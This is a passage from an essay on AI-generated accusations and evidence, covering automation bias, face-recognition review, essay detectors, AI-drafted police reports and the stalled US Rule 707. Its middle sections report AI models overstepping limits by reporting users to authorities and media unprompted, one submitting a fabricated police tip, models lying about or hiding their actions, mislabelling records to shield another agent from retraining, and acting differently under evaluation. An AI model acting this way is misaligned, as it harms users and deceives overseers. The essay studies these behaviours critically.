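Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a program's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Officials may likewise be less likely to reject a wrong flag if their software lets them accept it with one click but requires written reasons to reject it.

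Wrong AI advice can sway professionals too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists. Experience helped a lot, but the share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists.

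In two experiments in which participants judged a series of defendants, incorrect advice from a supposed AI system lowered their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement. A detective who opens a file because software flagged someone always sees its advice before forming a judgement.

It is less clear that people defer to a machine more than to a human adviser. In an earlier medical experiment, wrong advice did about the same harm whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person. Other researchers gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers found no automation bias, and participants treated an algorithm's prediction much like a human expert's.

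The same researchers did find selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefit scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If it does occur among officials, human review could make the outcomes less fair than the program's accusations alone, because reviewers would clear innocent people from stereotyped groups less often than other innocent people.

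Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, found a similar bias with faces. They showed 149 members of the public a photograph of a culprit and three candidates whom face recognition software had supposedly returned. All the candidates were presumably innocent. In one task, each candidate was randomly given a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the culprit, but the scores did not change whom they picked. In the other task, each candidate was randomly given a biography. Of the participants who picked someone, 51 per cent chose the man described as having similar past convictions, 26 per cent chose the man described as being in prison at the time, and 23 per cent chose the man described as having served in the coast guard.

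The participants had no training and nothing at stake, and most failed an attention check. The two tasks also used men of different races, so the experiment can't show whether a biography sways people more than a number does. But a police database is likely to attach this kind of biography to a booking photograph.

#### Jurors and judges

*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two Japanese experiments, each with more than 1,700 mock jurors. The researchers described a murder and gave participants opposite recommendations from an experienced judge and an AI system, one for prison and the other for a suspended sentence. Participants then chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). Their answers depended on whether the defendant had mitigating circumstances, such as a violent husband,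 but which adviser had recommended prison had no detectable effect.

Watamura and colleagues conclude that jurors may treat an AI's opinion as equal to a judge's, but their design can't establish that. The two recommendations always conflicted, so jurors who gave both equal weight and jurors who ignored both would have produced the same averages. Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed the data and found that the effect of the source was close to zero in the first experiment, while the results of the second were inconclusive. Both experiments were about sentencing, and the participants knew that their decisions wouldn't affect a real defendant, so the experiments are weak evidence about how a jury would treat a DNA ratio or a chatbot's opinion on guilt.

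*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports early evidence from a randomized trial of 1,559 serving Pakistani judges. One group received an AI assistant and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and general training, and the third received only general training. Judges with the targeted training were more likely to adopt the assistant. The trial is unusually valuable because the judges were handling real cases, but their greater use of the assistant could mean either better checking or more deference.

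### Do specialists do better?

The most relevant test of people who check accusations made by software took place in the Australian Passport Office, where staff compare an applicant's photograph with faces that software picks from existing passports. A match under another name suggests fraud. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave staff real passport photographs, each with eight candidates drawn from a database of more than a million. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the candidate showing the same person or say that none did. Half the lists contained a match.

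The 24 ordinary review officers, who used face recognition software in their daily work, were right 48.1 per cent of the time. A comparison group of 48 untrained people scored 47.6 per cent. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent but caught no fraudsters. Seven specialist facial examiners scored 69.1 per cent. They missed as many matches as the others but were less likely to pick a wrong face, the error that matters most to an innocent person. Length of service made no difference among the officers or the examiners, and individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent.

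The participants were professionals at their own workplace, but the task was a simulation and no applicant's passport was at stake. It also made the reviewers look more accurate than they would be in real work, where fraud is rarer. One estimate puts fraud at about one passport application in 400, so nearly every real list contains only innocent people, and a reviewer who often picks someone will nearly always pick the wrong person.

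Other research also finds an advantage for trained people. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the general public. Training did not seem to make the cadets more willing to accept correct advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested specialists on tasks like those in their own work. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had little knowledge of the task and good reason to hurry.

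This suggests that some laboratory results exaggerate the problem for conscientious professionals. But the radiologists show that expertise doesn't fully protect against it. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, misleading context lowered accuracy, and being good at recognising faces did not reduce the effect.

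### Does oversight legitimise faulty tools?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. People mostly can't do the oversight the policies require, and because the policies are written as if they can, a government may adopt a faulty program in the belief that a reviewer will catch its errors. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who approved the flag, although they chose the program and set her workload. Green would require agencies to justify using a program at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny before adopting it.

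*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer et al., 2026) supports the point about legitimacy. In the study, 7,651 people evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They thought decisions by an algorithm alone were less fair than a human's. The gap disappeared when a human had the final say over the algorithm's recommendation, even if that person barely scrutinised it, though not completely among all groups. Human review can therefore lose the accused much of the public's sympathy without giving them much protection.

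The results for specialists are the best reply to Green. Seven examiners beat ordinary staff by 20 percentage points, which suggests that an agency could recruit or train better reviewers instead of giving up on review. Criminal Legal News reports research in which the best results came from combining a face examiner with an algorithm, or at least two examiners with each other. A rule requiring reviewers of that quality would be worthwhile.

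Most reviewers are not that good. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report that only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained staff at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Green's argument therefore holds against rules that require a human reviewer without addressing her ability. The reply also depends on agencies measuring that ability, which they can do cheaply. They could slip known matches into candidate lists, as White and colleagues propose, or faces of people who cannot be guilty, as Stewart and Kukucka suggest. The results would let an agency estimate the two rejection rates, which were invented for the calculation above.

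### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, has one of the most detailed rules on human oversight. *Article 14* requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

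The article provides for authority and for some knowledge of the system's errors, but it does not mention how much time a reviewer should have or whether she should see evidence from other sources. Its approach to automation bias is also weak. Stewart and Kukucka note that bias usually works outside conscious awareness, so telling reviewers about it may achieve little. They propose that software shuffle the candidates and hide its scores until the reviewer has recorded a decision. A second reviewer would then check without knowing the first one's answer.

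Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as identifying people from street cameras. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If "separately" means that neither knows the other's view, the rule could bring much of the benefit in the table's last column. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, weakens the rule somewhat by allowing both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to have operated the system.

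A larger gap is the exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. EU or national lawmakers can drop the two-person check in those fields if they consider it disproportionate. Police could then arrest someone after one confirmation, even though a shopping centre might need two to turn a customer away.

Even where the check applies, it may amount to two people comparing the same two photographs. A close lookalike could fool both of them, and Article 14 does not require either to find out where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

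## What changes when the accuser is a language model?

A language model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that learned to write by predicting text from a large collection of documents. Unlike a breath machine or a DNA program, it can compare a witness statement with bank records and write a fluent accusation, although nobody built it specifically for that task. An official who asks it the same question twice may get two different answers, whereas two officers who separately check a face match at least see the same two photographs.

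### Different answers to the same question

A language model writes by scoring the possible next fragments of text and choosing one, usually with some randomness. If *z* is a fragment's score and *T* is a setting called the temperature, the chance of choosing fragment *i* is:

P(*i*) = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

Suppose an investigator asks for a one-word verdict on a claimant, and the model scores "fraud" at 2 and "honest" at 1. At a temperature of 1, it answers "fraud" 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88 per cent, and close to zero it is almost 100 per cent. These percentages measure how often the model gives that answer, not the probability that the claimant committed fraud. An agency can therefore make the answer consistent by lowering the temperature, but this leaves the scores unchanged and hides from the accused how close they were.

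Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of how AI models answer questions about Iran in Persian, found that between 4 and 21 per cent of prompts received a different rating when run a second time. The auditors had already withdrawn an earlier version because they had unknowingly mixed different retrieval systems in their comparison. If researchers looking for such differences can miss them, a benefits official probably will too.

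Because a model's answers vary between runs, an investigator can also keep asking until he gets the answer he wants. If a model labels an innocent claimant a fraudster in 20 per cent of runs, five runs will produce at least one accusation 67 per cent of the time. Someone who sees only an accusing run can't tell whether the other four cleared her.

Companies also replace their models often. New Jersey's courts required the Alcotest to print its software version on every result, but a version number is little use to a defendant if the vendor has withdrawn that version before her hearing. Outsiders also rarely know what is in a model's training data, which may include a newspaper article that named the suspect.

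### Guesses

A model can also answer when it does not know. A useful measure of this is its guess rate, the share of questions it doesn't get right that it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

The guess rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, which differs from the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 factual questions out of 100. One guesses on 60 per cent of the rest, so it gives 88 answers, of which 18 are wrong. The other guesses on 10 per cent, so it gives 73 answers, of which three are wrong. An agency that compared only their correct answers would see no difference, though the first model makes six times as many false statements. A model may guess more or less often when it makes accusations from a case file than when it answers factual questions, so an agency would have to measure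 its guess rate on the agency's own files.

### Reasons that did not drive the answer

Unlike a breath machine, a language model can explain its accusation, but the explanation may not describe what led to the accusation. Researchers often test this by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a clue that points to one option. Among the cases where the clue changed the answer, they count how often the model's written reasoning mentions the clue. Anthropic ran this test for the system card, or safety report, it published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and concluded that models were "still far from perfectly faithful".

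Later work is more mixed. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering give more faithful accounts of their reasoning, but not perfectly faithful ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison that had a similar result but tested only one type of clue on one set of questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model can keep writing out its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. A judge who reads a model's careful reasoning may therefore be reading a justification that the model wrote after settling on its answer.

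An experiment on labelling shows how this could affect an accused person. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave models records of an AI agent that had refused an instruction and asked whether the agent had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". One sentence of the prompt said which label developers would use to train the behaviour out of future models. When that sentence named the correct label, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong one in 74.4 per cent of calls. When it named the other label, the error rate on the same records fell to 3.3 per cent.

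In a second version, the model interviewed the agent and wrote a report before choosing a label. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong label in all ten runs when the correct one would lead to retraining, and in none when the sentence was reversed. In one report, it explained that the agent had followed a project instruction to pause and check with the researcher. A reader could not tell from that explanation that the label depended on its consequences.

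Lynch and colleagues chose refusals on ethical grounds that Claude models tend to approve of, and models from other companies made far fewer of these errors in the first version. All the errors favoured the agent under review. But an agency could accidentally recreate the conditions by telling a model that its flag will stop somebody's benefits. A strict definition of "non-compliant" helped considerably. With it, Opus 4.8 was right in 92.2 per cent of calls even when the correct label would lead to retraining.

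### AI-text detectors

Students were among the first to face accusations of this kind. AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a text, are classifiers rather than chatbots, but they give a student just as little to check. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that companies advertise accuracy of up to 99.6 per cent, mostly without verification, and that two-thirds of American teachers in a 2024 survey regularly used detectors.

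*Who Wrote This?* (2026) examines what a score such as "98% AI-generated" means. It could be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks like AI writing. A lecturer who reads it as the chance that the student cheated makes the same mistake as an officer who reads a face-match score as the chance of guilt.

*Who Wrote This?* recounts the best-known evidence against detectors, a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6 per cent, so a student could have lowered her risk of an accusation by using AI.

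Newer detectors are much better on some texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, and both very rarely labelled an essay "AI". However, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results were also counted. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) cites independent studies that found substantial errors in both directions, and notes that detectors don't separate fully generated prose from prose a student wrote with some AI help.

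The choice of threshold matters to a student who hands in many essays. If she submits 40 honest essays during her degree and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false flag, her chance of at least one is about 4 per cent. At 1 per cent per essay, it is 33 per cent. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but they probably cluster on students whose style resembles what the detector looks for. Such a student may be flagged several times, and a disciplinary panel could mistake the flags for a habit of cheating.

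#### Orion Newby

Orion Newby, a first-year student on the autism spectrum at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay that reportedly scored 100 per cent on Turnitin's AI detector. According to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*, the violation report gave no details of how the software reached that score. Newby said his only help came from a tutor in the university's programme for autistic students. Adelphi found against him and rejected his appeal, so he sued in July 2025. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that a second offence could have meant expulsion.

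In January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber ordered the university to clear his record. Newsday quotes her calling the decisions against him "without valid basis and devoid of reason". According to the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, Adelphi denied him the adviser and the meaningful hearing that its own code promised, and the same administrator decided the case and the appeal. Steptoe, another law firm, adds that the university did not consider his evidence.

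The law firms' accounts suggest that the court ruled only that Adelphi had no rational basis for its decision, although CBS News reported a finding that Newby did not use AI. The difference matters for the burden of proof because the university never had to show that its detector was reliable, while Newby had to hire a lawyer and show that the decision was arbitrary. His protection also came largely from Adelphi's code of conduct, so a student at a university with a weaker code might have lost.

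*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues for using detectors responsibly instead of banning them, and for having institutions, not individual instructors, set the rules. That seems reasonable if a flag only leads to a conversation with the student. The lecturer can ask her to explain her argument or show earlier drafts, which tests authorship better than a second detector would.

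### Police reports drafted by AI

Police officers now use AI to draft some of their reports. *SB 524* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) describes tools that turn body camera audio into a first draft, which the officer then reviews and finishes. Supporters value the time this saves.

California's governor signed SB 524 in October 2025 (Gov1, *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*). A report that an officer wrote with AI must disclose this and name the program on every page, and the officer must sign to confirm that he has reviewed the report and that its facts are true, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore. The police must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, according to the text that the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces.

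The defence can cross-examine the officer who signed the report, and the software's draft gives a lawyer material for doing so. Suppose a man says on camera, "I never had a knife", and the software drafts "he said he had a knife". If the officer signed that sentence unchanged, the footage and the draft show that the software made the error and the officer did not catch it. Without the draft, a lawyer could show only that the report was wrong.

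Under the law, a draft also does not count as the officer's own statement, according to the digest published by CalMatters. This is fair, since he didn't write it, but the rule makes it harder to accuse him of changing his story. A draft may also influence what he remembers before he corrects it. The audio doesn't capture a gesture or a bulge in a pocket unless somebody mentions it aloud, so the officer has to supply those facts from memory, and they are often what justifies a search.

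### Models that report their users

A model with email access can accuse someone without being asked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a simulated drug company whose staff planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from regulators. The prompt included the instruction to "act boldly in service of your values". The model found the evidence while handling a loosely related question and emailed two government agencies, copying in the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organisation ProPublica. Across 414 test conversations, Anthropic found surprising, high-impact actions of various kinds in 58 for Opus 4 and 45 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic warned that such reports could be mistaken if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

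In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI to test another, and reported that models sometimes tried to expose companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or releasing clean water into the ocean. When the researchers removed features of the scenario one at a time, models were less likely to report wrongdoing if the prompt gave them less freedom to act, if the company's leaders weren't involved, or if the wrongdoing was less serious. Whoever writes the prompt decides how much freedom the model has, and that freedom has no bearing on whether the accused is guilty.

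Models vary widely in how often they do this. Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* describes a July 2025 test in which Grok 4 contacted the government in every run and the media in 80 per cent. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test of 330 simulated workplaces, in which an agent that could send email had to summarise a folder of documents and was not told to report anything. Six of ten models reported users. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in more than 90 per cent of scenarios, GLM 5.1 in more than 35 per cent, and the other four in a small percentage.

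Some of those reports concerned private life. In scenarios about job-hunting, politics or personal errands, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the employee to a government body in 61 per cent of runs. It reported the employer for spying on staff in 36 per cent, and a single run could include both reports.

Most of these studies don't measure how often a report is mistaken, because the researchers planted real wrongdoing. Jeong and colleagues included 27 scenarios with nothing to report. Most models sent no reports about them, but only under a prompt that the researchers had tuned on those same scenarios. Even without that problem, a model that wrongly reported 5 per cent of innocent people would have about a one-in-four chance of making no false reports in 27 scenarios.

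As with benefit fraud, when serious fraud is rare, even a small error rate can make most reports wrong. If 10 of 10,000 workplaces conceal serious fraud, and a model reports nine of those and 1 per cent of the others, only 8 per cent of its reports are right. An inspector who receives one should treat it as a lead at most.

A model's reaction can also change from run to run, even when the person is guilty every time. Lynch and colleagues simulated a company founder who was hiding from investors that he had paid himself $35,000. In one run GPT-5.5 helped him by removing the payment from the accounts, in another it refused to send his misleading notice, and in a third it warned the investors from his laptop after he had told it to stop. In a different simulation of theirs, about an AI company misreporting a safety test, models rarely went this far. Confidential information left the company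 in at most 3 of 20 runs for any model.

Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes an AFP report that a Claude model has since submitted a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide to Philadelphia police, although its instructions barred it from creating accounts or submitting anything destructive. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a different case from the same month, in which the company itself reported a Florida woman who had told Claude about violent ideas, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. A court can examine her own words and ask Anthropic's staff why they called the police, but a fabricated tip may have no witness to question.

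### Cybercheck and evidence without a record

Cybercheck, made by Global Intelligence, shows how far an accusation can get when nobody can check it. An investigator enters the details of a case, and the software, which is not a chatbot, searches online data and produces a report that names a suspect and places that person near the scene. Its founder, Adam Mosher, testified that the process needs no human intervention, according to a WIRED investigation reproduced in the AI Incident Database, and police could buy a report for as little as $309. Police had used Cybercheck in nearly 8,000 cases in 40 states, according to an NBC News report in the same database.

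In one Texas murder case, a report placed the suspect's "cyber profile" near a roadside field where deputies had found a body. The placement was based on the profile's supposed contact with a wireless printer there, and its stated accuracy was 97.25 per cent. WIRED found little sign that police had asked for proof that the system worked. The prosecutor tried it out of curiosity and later said he was thankful he hadn't needed it to win.

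WIRED reported that Mosher testified there is no need to show how Cybercheck reaches its findings, because a skilled investigator would reach "the exact same results" from public data. That claim can be tested, and it did badly in practice. According to a timeline in the AI Incident Database, Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation ended a $30,000 contract after receiving leads it could not verify, and Yakima County in Washington stopped using the system because of repeated inaccuracies.

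A New York judge excluded Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or generally accepted, and an Ohio judge did the same when Mosher refused to disclose the method. Both rulings rightly left the burden on the party offering the evidence, but they protected people only at the admission stage. New York state police had already cited Cybercheck in the 2023 criminal complaint accusing Edward Holley of a murder committed 20 years earlier (Gomez, 2024, *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police*).

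A chatbot's accusation can leave just as little record if the detective keeps no log. Bellin's hearsay proposal would keep many such accusations from juries, but it wouldn't stop a detective from acting on one.

### What the accused can still test

Much of this becomes testable if the investigator logs the exact prompt, every document the model read, the model version, the settings and the complete output of every run, including any that cleared the suspect. If the vendor also keeps that version available, the defence can run it again, change the inputs and test it on cases with known answers.

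Repeated runs show how stable a model's answer is, but they are not independent evidence. If a model flags 80 per cent of guilty people and 10 per cent of innocent people in tests, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8. If its errors were random from run to run, three flags in a row would have a ratio of 8 × 8 × 8, or 512. If it instead flags the same people every time, perhaps because a certain kind of bank record triggers a flag, three flags are no stronger evidence than one, and the ratio is still 8. A court can learn which is closer to the truth only from tests on many cases where guilt or innocence is already known.

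Changing a model's input shows what its answer depends on. The Petri researchers and Lynch and colleagues both did this, varying one feature at a time and measuring how the results changed. A defence lawyer can do the same by rerunning an officer's prompt with changes. This doesn't require source code or an engineer, and it doesn't rely on the model's own explanation.

A capable model may be easier to question than a breath machine such as the Alcotest, which a driver can test only with the equipment and records that a court makes available. A lawyer can ask a language model in plain English which document supports each claim, then read the document. She can also ask for the best innocent explanation and follow it up. The model's accusation may give her more to check than a single number would, and running the model hundreds of times may cost less than hiring one expert witness.

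A model's answers about its own conduct are harder to trust. Jeong and colleagues asked four models whether they had contacted anyone about a user's data. All four told the truth every time, but when instructed to conceal the contact, they admitted fewer than 10 per cent of their reports. Lynch and colleagues saw Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly alter an experiment and admit it only under precise questioning. In other simulations it lied when asked. An accused person's lawyer therefore needs access to the operator's hidden instructions as well as to the model.

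Test cases with known answers are also harder to find for a language model than for a breath machine. A technician can mix an alcohol solution of known strength, but there is no equivalent for testing whether a model can tell if a man killed his neighbour. Closed criminal cases are an imperfect substitute because the model's training data may include the verdicts, and some of the verdicts are wrong. Narrow questions, such as whether two invoices describe the same purchase, are much easier to test.

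A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In 12 of 20 runs of the altered-experiment simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Lynch and colleagues cite work in which suppressing another model's internal signs of recognising a test raised its rate of blackmail in a simulation from zero to about 7 per cent. A rerun that a lawyer arranges for a hearing could differ from the run in which the model accused her client, so the log of the original run is better evidence of what happened than anything the model produces later.

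## What safeguards should AI evidence have to meet?

When a police officer repeats a chatbot's conclusion to a jury, as in Bellin's example, no US federal rule clearly requires the prosecutor to show that the chatbot is reliable, because Rule 702 applies to witnesses who testify as experts. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has worked on this problem since 2023. Its proposed Rule 707 drew objections from prosecutors and companies and has stalled.

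### The gap in the federal rules

Two existing rules cover the authenticity of computer output. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a system's output by describing the system and showing that it "produces an accurate result", but the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that it does. Rule 902(13) lets a certificate from a qualified person replace the live witness. The other side may still object that the output is unreliable, but neither rule requires the proponent to convince the judge that it is reliable.

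*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the judge who chairs the committee, gives the example of a face match presented by someone who pressed the button but has no idea how the system works. At the committee's May 2026 meeting, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, described a similar problem with phone data. She said a program that copies a phone's contents may need no expert, but the output of an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and relationships is an opinion. Andrea Roth added that a judge could currently admit such a tool's conclusions through a lay witness without testing their reliability.

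*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines the legal scholar Edward Imwinkelried's call to abolish that rule. Abolition would remove a misleading reference to accuracy, but someone would still have to write a test of reliability.

### The 2025 text and its critics

The committee published its first version of Rule 707 in August 2025. National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) explains that this version covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would have counted as expert testimony. The court could admit that evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The text exempted simple scientific instruments.

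The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Furman counts three that supported the rule as it stood, 27 that wanted changes and 27 that opposed it.

Some opponents thought the rule would let in more bad evidence. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents companies and their defence lawyers, predicted that courts would read it "as authorization, not as a hurdle" (*Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, praised the goal but warned that the text would admit more unreliable testimony, according to its summary, *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026). In its full comment, the foundation also objected that "machine-generated", taken literally, covers a computer printout (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

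The Justice Department said it would rather have no Rule 707. Its representative argued that judges can already demand an expert, that many tools in everyday use combine AI with other technology, and that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts. Owens replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence, and the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association agreed that the problem already existed.

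A rule for admitting a chatbot's opinion as evidence would help most in the courtrooms where judges are least careful, because those judges can admit the opinion today without any test. The fear that a rule would authorise such evidence is still reasonable. A cautious judge might now refuse to let a jury hear the opinion at all, and a rule would give the prosecutor a way to get it admitted.

A witness in a hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) raised a different objection, that Rule 702 was worded for human experts and machines need their own standards. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, answered that courts would then apply one standard when an expert presented an AI result and another when the result was presented without an expert.

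### The redraft of May 2026

The committee's preferred redraft replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and dropped the exemption for simple instruments. The proponent would have to show that the evidence will help the jury, has a sufficient basis in facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that were applied reliably. The proponent would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The proponent would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

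Capra had offered two stricter versions. One always required an expert to establish reliability before the judge, and the other also required an expert at trial, so that the defence could cross-examine someone. Committee members chose the flexible version partly because validation might one day make an expert unnecessary. The draft note partly makes up for the lack of a witness if no expert testifies, by suggesting that the judge warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

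According to the note, when nobody can explain an AI system, a court should usually find that the proponent has not shown it to be reliable. The proponent can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and prove that its error rate is low, for example with validation studies. Judges would also consider whether the tests resembled the case, whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, what records it keeps, and whether the opponent had enough information about it.

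The list is sensible, but the rule would reach fewer accusations than its supporters may expect. Its definition covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". Horizon added up transactions, so a court might well decide that it was not AI, in which case the rule would not have helped the sub-postmasters. The Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply to warrants, grand juries or sentencing, so Rule 707 could not have stopped the warrant for Porcha Woodruff or the charge against Michael Williams. A rule modelled on it would likewise not have kept COMPAS out of Eric Loomis's sentencing.

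### Since October 2026

The committee decided to consult technical experts and litigators before publishing the redraft. It met in Boston on 15 October 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice had urged it, in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, to ask whether it needed new AI rules at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project because of concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

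A revised rule would need a new round of public comment, and the Standing Committee, which oversees Furman's committee, would have to approve that round. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* already put any version more than three years from taking effect.

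The Boston meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, convincing fabrications made with AI. They matter here because a fabricated recording can itself be the accusation. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an informant whose fabricated audiovisual material led to a federal indictment in Texas, although nobody has established that he used AI. Such disputes still seem rare. Only 15 of 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

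A separate draft, Rule 901(c), would split the burden. A party who calls an item a deepfake would have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The Justice Department's representative asked how anybody could make the first showing if good fakes are undetectable. Capra suggested looking at circumstances, such as the device a recording came from. As Brinsa points out, at most two of the eight warning signs Capra later listed concern what a person can see or hear in the item. The others include missing original files and gaps in the chain of custody, so an accused person needs the file's history from the party that holds it.

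This resembles the English presumption that computers work correctly, under which the accused must raise a doubt first. But this burden is easier to meet, because a defendant can at least swear that he was somewhere else when the video shows him committing a crime, whereas Seema Misra had no comparable knowledge of Horizon's code.

### States and provinces

Utah adopted its own Rule 707 without waiting for the federal committee. The rule took effect on 6 March 2026, after both houses of the legislature approved it by two-thirds votes, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026). The Better Utah Institute, a policy group, explains that the rule applies expert standards to algorithmic output that a party presents without an expert, and exempts simple devices such as thermometers and scales. The rule is close to the 2025 federal text, so Utah's cases may show whether judges treat such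 a rule as a barrier to AI evidence or as an invitation to admit it.

Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to use "reasonable diligence" to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it, according to Mondaq's *AI Meets the Courtroom* (2025). That discourages fakes, but a genuine printout of an AI system's wrong accusation would pass. New York's new AI rule has a different purpose. It requires lawyers and parties who use AI to make sure that their court papers are accurate and cite real cases, according to Black's *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (2026).

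*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that, under the province's draft rules, a court could require a party offering AI-generated evidence to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and prompts, and the evidence that the system is reliable. If a party presents AI-generated material without disclosing what it is, the court would presume it inadmissible. Justice Peter Lauwers, who led the drafting, gives the example of two prompts. One asks an AI to compare a worker's productivity with her colleagues', and the other, which invites an accusation, asks it to compare her lack of productivity.

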